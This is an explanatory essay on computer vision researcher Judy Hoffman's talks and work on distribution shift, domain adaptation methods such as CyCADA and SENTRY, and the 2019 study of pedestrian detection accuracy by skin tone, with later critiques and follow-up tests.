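# Judy Hoffman on distribution shift and trustworthy computer vision: her talks and public statements

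## The problem Hoffman describes and the record of her statements

Judy Hoffman is a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Irvine. Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as the location of pedestrians or the edge of a road. Nearly all computer vision systems learn from example images, and they often do worse on images that look different from those examples. Most of Hoffman's work concerns this weakness.

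Hoffman describes this weakness most plainly in an interview for Georgia Tech's article *Faculty Member Earns NSF CAREER Award for Computer Vision and AI Research*. The article appeared on October 3, 2022, according to Georgia Tech's author page *Nathan Deen*. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, had given Hoffman a CAREER award, a five-year grant for early-career researchers.

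Her example is a self-driving car with cameras on every side that feed a vision system. The system has learned from millions of images to recognize things like another car switching lanes or a person on a crosswalk. Then the car goes to a new city where the street signs look different, or to a country road with an unfamiliar layout, or it runs into snow or fog. Hoffman said the system can get worse at recognizing what it is supposed to if it has not seen such scenes before, and she called today's systems "brittle".

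The interview contains two reasons why showing the system more examples isn't a simple solution, and they call for different remedies. The first is that much of the training data is expensive because people collect, curate and annotate it by hand. The second is that some circumstances seldom occur. Hoffman said that the technology already works in most circumstances and that the key challenge is the rest. These are "inherently rare", so "you're not going to have them in your core training data", and a system has to handle them as they arrive.

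The rarity argument is the stronger of the two, but it doesn't really fit her own examples. Snow is common, and a company could drive its cars through a northern winter and label the footage, with cost as the only obstacle. The argument fits events like a mattress sliding off a truck at dusk, which nobody can film in enough variety in advance.

Hoffman suggests that a system can handle new scenes by looking for "landmarks". Deen paraphrases these as objects that appear frequently in images, while Hoffman's quoted words describe them as pieces of the new scene that match something the system has seen before. For example, when a car drives in snow for the first time, the lane markings are hidden, but the traffic lights and other cars look much the same as before. The system can use those as fixed points to guide its learning about the rest of the scene. This only works if the old and new scenes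 overlap and the system identifies the landmarks correctly. If it mistakes a snowbank for a parked car, it will learn from its own error. The interview does not cover this difficulty.

The NSF's award abstract, *CAREER*, is more exact about speed. It begins with the observation that people struggle to see when they enter a dark room but quickly adjust. If human drivers lost sight of the road the first time they drove at twilight or in snow, the abstract says, they would need many hours in the passenger seat, in every kind of weather and in many cities, before anyone let them drive. Existing adaptation methods are slow because they need substantial new observations before they can update. This is a serious problem for the rarity argument, since a method that needs thousands of snowy images can't help in the first ten minutes of snow. The project proposed to adapt from limited observations,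 without going back to a large store of older data. Hoffman gave the interview at the start of the grant, so it is evidence of what she thought the problem was, not of whether she could solve it.

In the article's boldest claim, Deen writes that cars which adapt without human help are the only way to make self-driving a reality. Hoffman's quoted words are milder. She says there is "a fair amount of work to do" before the technology goes into a car, and that the work is needed "to solve those last miles".

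### The terms, with the car as the example

The interview gets by without technical vocabulary. The rest of Hoffman's record does not.

*Dataset bias* means the ways a collection of training images fails to represent the world where people will use the model. Hoffman's Berkeley dissertation, *Adaptive Learning Algorithms for Transferable Visual Recognition*, gives the example of a pedestrian detector that may do worse in Rome after training on images from Palo Alto, which include no Roman streets. Hoffman, Rodner and colleagues' *Domain Adaptation Project*, an early web page of her research group, lists many other sources of bias, including viewing angle, resolution, motion blur, lighting, background clutter and the camera itself.

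*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. People often swap the two terms because they are close in meaning, but the gaps in the Palo Alto collection exist before anyone uses the model, and the shift occurs when someone drives with it in Rome.

The labeled data a model learns from, here from Palo Alto, is the *source*, and the new setting in which it must work, here Rome, is the *target*. The source images $x$ and their labels $y$ can be treated as draws from a probability distribution $P_S(x, y)$, and those the car encounters in Rome as draws from another, $P_T(x, y)$. Training aims for a low average error under $P_S$. If the two distributions are the same, a low error on new source images is good evidence of a low error in use. If they differ, a model that scores very well on test images from Palo Alto may still make many errors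 in Rome.

Hoffman, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied this situation in *FCNs in the Wild* for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image by what it shows, such as road or pedestrian. They warned that results may degrade significantly when a model is trained in one city and tested in another, or in different weather. They proposed what they described as the first method for adapting a segmentation model to a new setting.

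*Domain adaptation* means adjusting a model with data from the target, usually unlabeled. The car's maker might record a week of driving in Rome and let an algorithm adjust the model to the unlabeled footage. *Domain generalization* is harder because the model has to work in new settings without any data from them. In a typical test, *Bridge* (2026) trains a model on 19,395 images of sunny daytime driving and then tests it on clear nights, rainy nights, rainy dusk and daytime fog.

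Adaptation requires knowing in advance where the car will drive and having images from there, while generalization requires neither but has to prepare the model for conditions that nobody has specified. According to the NSF abstract, earlier work aimed at one or the other, and Hoffman proposed to alternate between them, training models to generalize in a way that also makes later adaptation easier.

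The last term is *pretrained model*, a model trained on a large general dataset and then adapted to particular tasks. The largest and most general are called *foundation models*. A car maker can start from one of these and adapt it with its own road images. The general dataset may well include snow, but that may not eliminate the problem. In *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) had already cited reports that training on a large dataset "reduces, but does not remove, dataset bias".

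Pretrained models have grown enormously since then, but researchers are still working on the same weather conditions. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) builds on two of these models, CLIP and DINOv2, and includes fog, rain, snow and night among its driving tests. *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (2026) reports that modern segmentation models still degrade sharply in rain, darkness, snow, haze and glare. Its main finding, after more than 45 training configurations, was that a good score on the validation images, which are held back to check progress, did not carry over to unseen test scenes. These results show that the difficulty Hoffman described in 2022 had not disappeared by 2026. But the benchmark has only 513 training scenes, all from fixed outdoor cameras, so it is weak evidence about a company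 with a fleet of cars and a great deal of footage.

### Career

As an undergraduate at Berkeley, Hoffman worked in Ken Goldberg's robotics laboratory, partly on medical imaging for surgical robots. Early in her doctorate she heard a talk on domain adaptation by Kate Saenko, then a postdoctoral researcher. "I found that problem fascinating," she told CVPR Daily's *Women in Computer Vision* in 2021. She finished her PhD at Berkeley in 2016 under Trevor Darrell, then held postdoctoral posts at Stanford and Berkeley. She spent a year at Facebook AI Research from August 2018 and joined Georgia Tech as an assistant professor in August 2019. In 2023 she received the PAMI Young Researcher Award, which goes to one or two early-career vision researchers a year. Hoffman announced on her website a move to UC Irvine as an associate professor from January 2026, and UC Irvine's *Our people* lists her as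 co-director of the university's machine learning center, with Stephan Mandt.

### What survives of the talks

Hoffman has given many public talks, but very little of what she said is available in writing. Her *Complete C.V.*, dated November 27, 2024, lists 32 keynotes and 33 invited seminars, though one of the "keynotes" is a panel on safety and hype in AI. Most of the 65 have a title, place and year on record, and some also have an abstract.

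The fullest written record is the National Academies' *Recent Trends in Machine Learning, Part 3* (2019), which summarizes a talk Hoffman gave in December 2018 at a workshop held by the Academies, which advise the US government on science. Some recordings also exist. The Technical University of Munich streamed its lecture series live on YouTube, including her March 2021 talk on bias. Class Central's *Responsible Computer Vision*, a catalog entry for a YouTube video, lists the chapter titles of a tutorial talk. The talk is almost certainly hers, since the titles include two of her group's projects and fit a June 2022 entry in her CV. Hoffman's *Presentations* page links to slides for four early talks.

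Interviews add little to the record. Hoffman was a guest on Devi Parikh's *Humans of AI*, a series designed to avoid discussing AI and the guests' work. One of her few general remarks about AI appears in Georgia Trend's *AI*, a sponsored feature from a 2023 Georgia Tech campaign. Speaking about employment, she said, "Some jobs will go away and some new jobs will emerge," and added that it is hard to predict which.

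So the titles have to carry more weight than titles should. Sorted by year, the 65 entries look like this:

| Years | Entries | What recurs in the titles |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | 3 | "Adapting" or "Adaptation" in all three |
| 2017–2018 | 21 | "Adversarial" in 16 |
| 2019–2022 | 30 | "Bias" or "Biased" in 12 |
| 2023 | 9 | "Reliable Vision for a Changing World" four times |
| 2024 | 2 | "Efficient Use of Foundation Models for Vision" both times |

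"Adversarial" in the 2017 and 2018 titles refers to a method of domain adaptation in which one part of a system learns to tell source images from target images while another learns to make them indistinguishable. "Bias" first appears in a talk title in 2019, in "How Dataset Bias Leads to Learned Model Failures". Five talks in 2020 and 2021 were titled "Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Visual Recognition". The new titles probably reflect a real change in Hoffman's interests, because she told CVPR Daily that over the last few years she had broadened them from domain adaptation to robustness in general, and to the way data can affect some populations differently from others.

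Still, the counts need discounting. The 16 "adversarial" entries share three titles, and one, "Adaptive Adversarial Learning for a Diverse Visual World", accounts for 11 of them, all in 2018. Hoffman was looking for a job that year. The CMU Robotics Institute's *Faculty Candidate* carries the abstract for her visit to Carnegie Mellon, one of the 11 stops, and two others, Facebook AI Research and Georgia Tech, later employed her. Candidates usually give the same talk everywhere, so the 11 entries are better evidence of a spring job search than of 11 separate decisions about what mattered. The 2024 row is even weaker evidence because it covers only two workshops at one conference in one month.

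Hoffman has also given similar talks under titles that suggest different subjects. The Carnegie Mellon abstract described a method for "enabling recognition models to generalize to previously unseen worlds". Three years later, the abstract for Georgia Tech's *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Vision Systems* (2021) used the same phrase, again about transferring information between visual environments. Hoffman also discussed bias a year before the word appeared in her titles. Her 2018 talk to the National Academies was called "Domain Adaptation", but according to the written summary, she discussed biased training data at the outset.

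The subject of a workshop keynote also depends on who invites the speaker, since a workshop on efficient models will tend to get a talk on efficiency. The workshops Hoffman helped to run give a slightly different picture of the same years. In *Education & Experience*, she lists two on responsible computer vision, in 2021 and 2022, which fits the titles about bias, but also two on adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to images altered to fool a model.

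A list of titles cannot show what evidence she offered, how confident she was, what she conceded to objections from the audience, or whether she ever changed her mind. The list also ends in November 2024. Her website mentions two invited talks in 2025, one at a workshop on uncertainty and one at a workshop on the next generation of data, but gives no title for either.

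## The 2018 National Academies talk on adapting models without new labels

On December 12, 2018, Hoffman spoke at a National Academies workshop on making machine learning robust to attacks and anomalies. Many such attacks fool a model with slightly altered images. Hoffman argued that a model can also fail without an attacker, because of ordinary bias in its training data. The National Academies summarized her talk in the third person, so her exact wording is not on record.

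Hoffman began with ImageNet, a contest in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Accuracy had become nearly perfect as researchers trained larger models on millions of examples. People expect similar results in real applications, but she said they are unlikely to get them. Photographs from social media, for instance, tend to be sharp, well lit and well composed, because people choose which ones to post. Nobody selects the images from a car's camera this way, so a model's high accuracy on social media photographs is a poor guide to its accuracy on the car's images.

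Hoffman's alternative to labeling images from the new setting was domain adaptation with a large collection of unlabeled images from that setting. In *Adversarial Domain Adaptation and Adversarial Robustness*, slides from about 2019, she put the cost of labeling a driving scene at $10 to $12 per image. At that price, labeling the roughly 20,000 street images in her main driving experiment would have cost $200,000 or more, and the next city or season would need its own labels. She also noted that some images are private or proprietary.

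### Estimating the distance between source and target

Hoffman told the workshop that the error in the new setting depends on how far apart source and target are, and that an algorithm can reduce this distance directly. The summary has no formula, but the result behind her remark is a well-known theorem from 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give it in a form that, leaving out a small term for the limited number of images, comes to this:

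$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda^*$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of source and target images that a classifier $h$ gets wrong, and $d(S,T)$ is the distance between the two collections. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier can achieve. If no classifier could do well on both collections, adapting one from source to target would be unlikely to work.

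A domain classifier gives an estimate of the distance. Suppose we train one on equal numbers of source and target images and it makes errors at rate $e$. Let $A$ be the set of images it labels "source". Its error rate is the average of its two kinds of mistake, so $e = \frac{1}{2}[P_S(\text{not } A) + P_T(A)]$, and therefore $P_S(A) - P_T(A) = 1 - 2e$. In the theorem's original convention the distance is twice the largest such gap, which gives

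$$d \approx 2(1 - 2e).$$

The distance is 1.6 if the domain classifier is wrong 10% of the time, and 0 if it is wrong 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The estimate depends on the quality of the domain classifier, because a weak one will make two very different collections look alike.

The bound is nearly useless as a forecast, but it is attractive because it identifies a quantity that researchers can reduce without target labels. With a source error of 5% and a domain classifier that errs 10% of the time, the upper limit on target error is 85% plus $\lambda^*$. If the domain classifier's error rises to 45%, the limit drops to 15% plus $\lambda^*$.

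They reduce it by changing the features. Training alternates between two steps. First, the domain classifier learns to separate source from target images by their features. Then the network that produces the features changes so that the domain classifier makes more mistakes, while the object classifier must still classify the labeled source images correctly. The steps repeat until no domain classifier can tell the two collections apart. The object classifier, which was trained only with source labels, should then work better on target images.

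This is domain-adversarial training. Earlier methods matched simpler statistics, such as the average feature values of the two collections. In her slides, Hoffman credits the adversarial version to Ganin and Lempitsky in 2015 and to two papers she wrote with Tzeng and others. The University of Maryland's abstract for *Adaptive Adversarial Learning for a Diverse Visual World*, one of her 2018 job talks, describes the method as a "general purpose" algorithm and mentions applications from driving scenes to recognizing actions in video.

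Hoffman also taught the subject in tutorials at two major computer vision conferences. Her CV lists "Adversarial Domain Adaptation" at a CVPR 2018 tutorial on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which create images through a similar contest between two networks, and a domain adaptation talk at an ICCV 2019 tutorial on learning with limited labels. Neither talk seems to have public slides or video. Ian Goodfellow's *Introduction to GANs* (2018), the introductory slides for the CVPR tutorial, confirms only that she covered domain adaptation. The nearest substitute is her May 2019 talk, also titled "Adversarial Domain Adaptation", for which MIT's *GANocracy* (2019) lists slides but no video.

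### CyCADA

Hoffman's own group pointed out that matching features can align the wrong categories. The source and target features can overlap perfectly even when the features of target cars land on those of source bicycles. Features deep inside a network can also miss differences in texture and color that matter for the task. The main method of the talk, *CyCADA* (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2017), therefore adapts the images as well as the features.

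Hoffman explained the method using labeled house numbers from Google Street View as the source and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without its labels as the target. One network redraws each house number in the style of MNIST, and a second learns to tell the redrawn digits from real ones. A third turns the redrawn digit back into a house number, and training penalizes any difference from the original, which is meant to keep the content of the image intact.

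The system often fails to preserve a digit's value. It can redraw a house number as a convincing handwritten digit of the wrong value and still recover the original perfectly. A classifier trained on such images would learn wrong labels. To discourage this, the group used a classifier trained on the house numbers to classify each image before and after translation, and penalized changes in its prediction during training. This classifier performs poorly on MNIST, but Hoffman considered it a useful cue. The group then trained a new classifier on the redrawn images with their original labels and aligned its features with those of the target.

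Without adaptation, a classifier trained on house numbers correctly classified 67.1% of MNIST digits. CyCADA raised this to 90.4%, compared with 99.2% for a classifier trained on MNIST's own labels. Redrawing alone reached 70.3%, and an earlier method from the group that aligned only features reached 76.0%, so most of the gain came from combining the two.

Hoffman then showed three driving cases: adapting from the German streets of the Cityscapes dataset to San Francisco, from fall to winter in computer-generated scenes, and from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* to Cityscapes. The last is the hardest and the best documented. Hoffman and colleagues trained on 24,966 labeled game images and 19,998 unlabeled real ones, then tested on 500 real images with 19 categories. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels the model labels correctly. The other columns use intersection over union (IoU). For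 each category, IoU is the number of pixels that both the model and the human labels assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it.

| Training | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Person IoU | Bicycle IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game images, no adaptation | 54.0% | 17.9 | 24.5 | 0.0 |
| Game images with CyCADA | 83.6% | 35.4 | 50.5 | 0.0 |
| Labeled real images | 93.1% | 60.3 | 65.6 | 65.1 |

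CyCADA recovered about three quarters of the pixel accuracy lost in the move from game to street, and about 40% of the lost mean IoU. Mean IoU is the better guide for a car, because road, buildings and sky fill most of a street scene and a model can score well on pixel accuracy while missing every bicycle, as CyCADA did.

The group also left the meaning check out of the driving experiments because its computers did not have enough memory. The driving results are therefore evidence for translation, reconstruction and feature alignment, but not for the meaning check, which had fixed the failure in the digit experiments.

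Some of the translations were odd. The system learned to add a hood ornament at the bottom of game images, presumably because the Cityscapes car had one, and in the winter scenes it put snow on the sidewalks but not on the road. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland asked at the workshop whether the adaptation was turning the images grey, and Hoffman said yes. The visibility of these oddities is partly an advantage of the method. Without target labels, nobody can measure whether adaptation has helped, but people can at least look at the translated images as a sanity check.

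CyCADA is now history. Other groups had passed its driving scores by 2019. The theoretical trouble with matching distributions has lasted longer.

### When matching makes things worse

In January 2019, the month after the talk, Zhao and colleagues showed that matched features and a low source error do not guarantee a low target error. Their objection concerns $\lambda^*$, which depends on the features and so changes as training changes them, though it is easy to treat as a small constant.

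Their counterexample uses points on a line. Source points lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target points lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The simple rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies every source and target point correctly, so $\lambda^*$ is 0. Shifting the source points up by 1 and the target points down by 1 makes both sets evenly fill the interval from 0 to 1, so no domain classifier can separate them. But the source and target labels are now opposite at every point, so any classifier that is right about all the source points is wrong about all the target points, and $\lambda^*$ rises from 0 to 1.

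This is the car-and-bicycle swap again, and CyCADA's meaning check is a sensible defense against it. The check does not address a second problem, which arises when the categories occur in different proportions.

Suppose that half the source images show a pedestrian but only a tenth of the target images do. If the features match perfectly, the classifier must answer "pedestrian" equally often in both settings, because it sees the same mix of features in each. If it is also perfect on the source, it answers "pedestrian" half the time. It therefore answers "pedestrian" for half the target images, and since only a tenth contain one, at least 40% of its target answers are false alarms. No cleverer algorithm can avoid this, because the result follows from counting. (The general theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove guarantees only about 7% in this case. They acknowledge that their bound is not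 always the tightest.)

They also prove that using different transformations for source and target does not help, so CyCADA's step of redrawing the source images first does not avoid the problem. CyCADA's own results may even show it. Bicycles are rare in the game images. With a second network design, translation alone raised the bicycle score from 1.4 to 28.7, and adding feature alignment cut it to 20.4, although the average over all categories rose. This is one category in one experiment, and the drop could have other explanations.

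How much the objection matters in practice depends on how far training goes. The 40% floor assumes perfect matching, which real training seldom achieves. In digit experiments by Zhao and colleagues, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked, and then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. Stopping at the peak would avoid most of the damage, but finding the peak requires target labels, which the method was designed to do without.

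### Selective adaptation

Hoffman's group accepted the objection. In *SENTRY*, Prabhu, Khare and colleagues (2020) write that matching distributions "is not expected to succeed" when category proportions change. Viraj Prabhu was Hoffman's doctoral student, and Hoffman is the paper's senior author. Their method has no domain classifier. It trains the model on its own guesses about target images, treating guesses that seem reliable differently from the rest.

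Learning from one's own guesses is risky, since a model that is confidently wrong becomes more so. Using only the most confident guesses doesn't solve this, because a model's confidence is often unreliable after a distribution shift. SENTRY tests stability instead. It makes three altered copies of each target image, using random changes that should not affect what the image shows, and compares the model's answer for each copy with its answer for the original. If most of them agree, training makes the model more confident about that image. If most disagree, training makes it less confident. The measure of confidence is entropy,

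$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to category $c$. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one category.

Two further parts deal with the balance between categories. One rewards the model for predicting all categories about equally often, which by itself would be a mistake if the target data were unbalanced. The other corrects for this by sampling training images so that each category appears about equally often, using true labels for the source images and the model's current predictions for the target images.

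Prabhu and colleagues report the best results to that date on 27 of 31 shifts between datasets. Their most useful experiment for the present question goes back to house numbers and MNIST. They made the unlabeled MNIST training set more and more unbalanced while keeping its size fixed, and tested on the ordinary MNIST test set:

| Largest category ÷ smallest | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial training | SENTRY |
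|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.1% | 68.0% | 92.9% |
| 20 | 68.1% | 71.5% | 93.9% |
| 50 | 68.1% | 66.9% | 85.6% |
| 100 | 68.1% | 60.6% | 85.6% |

With the most unbalanced target, domain-adversarial training did worse than leaving the model alone, as we would expect from the theory. But it also gained nothing when the target was balanced, so unequal proportions can't be its only problem here. They are a real limit on matching, but they don't always make it useless. On DomainNet, a set of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art whose categories naturally occur in different proportions, domain-adversarial training raised average accuracy from 66.8% to 74.5%, and SENTRY reached 81.4%.

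Most of SENTRY's advantage comes from selecting which target images the model should become more confident about. In a test of adapting from clip art to sketches, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 68.8% when the model was trained to be more confident about every target image, whether or not its predictions were stable. Removing the balanced sampling lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The stability test is SENTRY's weak spot, because a model that mistakes a snowbank for a parked car may keep doing so however the picture is cropped or recolored. In the same clip-art experiment, between a fifth and a quarter of the guesses that passed the test were wrong. On a harder shift, from photographs to clip art with deliberately reversed proportions, SENTRY scored 56.8%, while a version that used the true labels to decide which guesses to trust scored 80.1%. In her later remark about "landmarks,"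 Hoffman relies on the same hope, that what a model recognizes reliably can help it recognize the rest.

Hoffman took up the idea in her talks in 2021. Her CV lists "Selective Domain Adaptation" at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois, and "Detecting Reliable Instances for Learning" at a CVPR tutorial on adversarial machine learning. The second title describes SENTRY's stability test almost exactly. The Carnegie Mellon talk's connection is less clear, because the abstract in Carnegie Mellon's *VASC Seminar* (2021) does not mention SENTRY and instead highlights a way to choose which existing model to start from for a new task. "Selective" in that talk may have referred to choosing models as much as choosing images. The idea continued in a project called "Reliable Visual Adaptation through Selective Learning", for which Google gave Hoffman $60,000 in 2022.

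### The questions she left open

CyCADA and SENTRY both assume a clear line between two settings, the source and the target. Toward the end of the 2018 talk, Hoffman described a camera at a traffic intersection whose task stays the same while the scene keeps changing, with no clear point where the source ends and the target begins. She wanted models that react to new situations and learn quickly from few examples without forgetting what they have already learned.

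Rama Chellappa, also of the University of Maryland, asked her about the field's short- and long-term issues. Hoffman said researchers should rethink the notion of a domain. She raised the issue of continuous change and asked how best to combine information from many datasets instead of one. She also wanted more attention to overall robustness, so that natural or artificial changes would affect the initial model less.

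Hoffman was already working on these problems. Her CV lists a 2018 workshop paper on continuously shifting domains and a paper on learning from multiple sources at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference held the same month as the talk. For robustness, her slides from about 2019 describe a penalty on how sharply a model's outputs change when an image's pixels change slightly. On MNIST, images had to be altered more to change the answers of a model trained this way. She ended those slides by asking whether the same penalty could help a model adapt without labels, and whether a model could adapt to an attacker as it does to a new city. A project on label-efficient networks, which need few labeled examples, followed in May 2019, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

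## Pedestrian detection by skin tone and the talks on dataset bias

Two months after the National Academies talk, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) reported in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* that standard detectors scored lower on pedestrians with darker skin.

Hoffman told CVPR Daily that she had left medical imaging for fundamental technical problems because working so close to one application limited her impact. Her later interest in unequal effects on people grew out of her work on robustness. In the abstract of her autumn 2021 seminar at Georgia Tech, she connects robustness and unequal effects through dataset bias, which can harm "underrepresented subpopulations". A model trained on few images of people with dark skin may fail to detect them for the same reason that a model trained on few images of Roman streets may fail in Rome.

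The analogy is good but incomplete, because unequal errors don't require any distribution shift. Suppose 78% of the pedestrians in a dataset have lighter skin and 22% have darker skin, and a detector misses 5% of the first group and 15% of the second. It misses 7.2% overall. If the streets where the car drives have the same mix of people, 7.2% is an accurate forecast of the overall miss rate, but it doesn't show that the detector is three times as likely to miss a pedestrian with darker skin. Domain adaptation has no shift to correct here, since the source and target are the same.

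### The pedestrian study

Wilson and colleagues used BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They divided pedestrians into lighter (types 1 to 3) and darker (types 4 to 6) groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns in sunlight. At first they tried to label everyone, but even a single annotator labeled the same small image differently at different times. They therefore kept only people whose bounding box, the rectangle around a person, covered at least 10,000 pixels. They themselves labeled the 487 such people in the validation images. For the training images, they hired three online workers to label each person and kept a label if at least two agreed.

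They then ran eight versions of two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. All eight had been trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, and not on BDD100K. The score was average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people and makes fewer false detections. A detection counts only if its box overlaps enough with the human-drawn one, as measured by intersection over union (IoU). An IoU threshold of 0.75 requires a closer match than 0.5, and the overall score averages ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The table gives averages for the eight detectors, with the lighter group first.

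| Test images | Overall | Loose fit | Tight fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 59.2 / 54.6 | 92.0 / 91.4 | 67.1 / 55.9 |
| Validation set, nobody partly hidden | 63.5 / 58.7 | 94.9 / 94.8 | 74.6 / 62.1 |
| Training set | 56.2 / 57.6 | 90.7 / 93.2 | 62.0 / 62.2 |
| Training set, nobody partly hidden | 60.6 / 59.6 | 94.6 / 95.1 | 68.6 / 65.1 |

The first row contains the gap of about five points that the study is known for. When loosely fitting boxes counted as detections, the gap was only 0.6 points, so the detectors apparently found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. Georgia Tech's *Research Reveals Possibly Fatal Consequences of Algorithmic Bias* misinterpreted the larger gap when it described the models as nearly 5 percent less likely to detect darker-skinned pedestrians. Drawing an inaccurate box is a different failure from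 missing a pedestrian, though it could still matter if a car uses the box to judge where someone is standing.

The result in the third row is a more serious difficulty, and Wilson and colleagues report it only in their appendix. Because the eight detectors were not trained on BDD100K, its much larger training set, with 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, could serve as a second test. The detectors scored slightly higher on the darker-skinned group in this set. Wilson and colleagues found that partly hidden people had a large effect on this result. With those people removed, the detectors again scored higher on the lighter-skinned group, but by 1.0 points instead of 4.8. In the main text they write that the pattern persists on the larger set, which is true only after this removal.

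They acknowledged that the sample was small. The validation set had only 100 darker-skinned people, so by their cautious estimate, that group's score was accurate only to within about 17 points. They would have needed about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people to confirm a five-point gap, and they knew of no academic driving dataset that large.

The control for time of day has the same weakness. Using a detector trained on BDD100K, Wilson and colleagues found a daytime gap of 2.6 points, close to the 2.8 for all hours. At night the detector scored higher on the darker-skinned group, 50.8 to 43.3, but that group contained only 15 people. To control for size, they excluded small figures but did not compare people of equal size among the rest, so one group could still have stood closer to the camera on average.

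### Why training favors the larger group

BDD100K's training images have about 3.5 lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned one. Training tries to reduce the total loss, a measure of error added up over all examples. Suppose a change to the model lowers the loss by 1 for each of the 2,724 lighter-skinned people and raises it by 3 for each of the 789 darker-skinned people. The total changes by

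$$-2{,}724 + 3 \times 789 = -357.$$

The total loss falls, so training pushes the model toward the change, although it raises the loss for each darker-skinned person by three times as much as it lowers the loss for each lighter-skinned person. If every darker-skinned person counts three times, the sum becomes $-2{,}724 + 3 \times 3 \times 789 = +4{,}377$, and training pushes the model away from the change.

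Wilson and colleagues tried this weight of 3 on a detector trained on BDD100K. When a tight fit was required, the darker group's score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 and the lighter group's from 59.8 to 63.4, so the gap shrank from 6.3 points to 5.1. Georgia Tech's article credits the team with correcting the inequity, but in the paper they claim only to have partly reduced it. Both groups gained, which is odd because a simple trade-off between them would have lowered the lighter group's score. The extra weight may have helped for another reason, perhaps by emphasizing large, clearly visible people in general during training.

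The imbalance in BDD100K can't explain the five-point gap, because the eight detectors that showed the gap were trained on COCO. COCO may also be imbalanced, but the study did not measure that.

### Criticism and later tests

According to Georgia Tech, much of the criticism was that the researchers had not tested any model or training data that the self-driving industry uses. The reply was that these are not public. "Companies don't want the public to know about any issues of inaccuracy," Morgenstern said. This is a fair defense of the researchers, but the objection still holds, because nobody can infer from two research detectors how a particular company's car behaves. Morgenstern is the only author the article quotes, so we can't tell from it how Hoffman would have answered.

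The skin-type labels are open to question too. *TrustSkin* (2025), a study of software that reads emotion from faces, calls the Fitzpatrick scale biased toward lighter skin and unsuitable for fairness tests. It also says that lighting and the annotator's own bias affect skin-tone labels, which is a particular problem for street scenes.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) provide the closest thing to an independent check in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They tested eight detectors, including four built specifically for pedestrians, and criticized the 2019 study for using one dataset and two general-purpose detectors. The share of people the detectors missed differed by only 0.44 percentage points between lighter and darker skin, which agrees with the small loose-fit gap of 2019. But the check is only partly independent, because Li and colleagues also used BDD100K for skin tone, with existing labels.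 They had 3,513 labels, the same number Wilson and colleagues had collected for the training images.

Li and colleagues found a far larger gap by age. The detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults, averaged over four sets of images. The evidence that a car may fail to detect someone is much stronger for children than for people with darker skin.

In the largest recent test, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, 400 times as many as in the 2019 validation set. It did not test skin tone. European driving data may not help much with that, since Li and colleagues found so few dark-skinned people in theirs that they gave up labeling them. The 2025 study found that detectors do worse on people with parallel legs, with straight arms, or seen from the side.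 The last group is worrying because it includes people crossing in front of the car. The 2019 study did not control for pose, so a difference in how its two groups were standing could have contributed to the gap it found.

Hoffman's own follow-up was about hidden causes of this kind. Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *ICON²*, with Hoffman as a co-author, studied the income of New York City neighborhoods instead of skin tone. They argued that a bare difference in scores can mislead, because one group's images may simply be harder. Their method first estimates how much of a gap each possible cause could produce by itself:

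$$\text{ProxyAP}_a = \sum_e P(e \mid a)\, \text{AP}_e$$

Here $P(e \mid a)$ is the share of objects in group $a$ with property $e$, such as being small, and $\text{AP}_e$ is the detector's score on all objects with that property. Suppose a detector scores 60 on large cars and 20 on small ones. If half the cars in low-income areas look small in the images, but only a quarter in high-income areas do, the predicted scores based on size alone are 40 for low-income areas and 50 for high-income areas. The second step holds the most likely cause fixed, for example by comparing only small cars, and measures how much of the gap remains. Neither step requires retraining the detector.

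For cars, the detector scored 48.7 in low-income areas and 53.2 in high-income ones. Holding size fixed cut the standard deviation across income groups from 2.38 to 1.20. For pedestrians, the detector scored higher in low-income areas (38.6) than in high-income ones (29.7), and controlling for such factors explained little of the difference. Holding occlusion fixed lowered the standard deviation only from 4.80 to 4.45, and holding size fixed raised it to 5.89.

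Sudhakar and colleagues could test only one cause at a time, because BDD100K had too few images to test combinations, and they claim correlation, not causation. A neighborhood's income is also a poor guide to who is walking there. Their work neither confirms nor overturns the skin-tone result. Its practical use is in choosing a remedy. If small cars are the problem, a developer needs a detector that is better at small objects. If low-income areas have too many night images, as they did in BDD100K, the developer needs a better balance of day and night images. Adding more images from poor neighborhoods may not help with either problem.

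### The talks, 2019 to 2022

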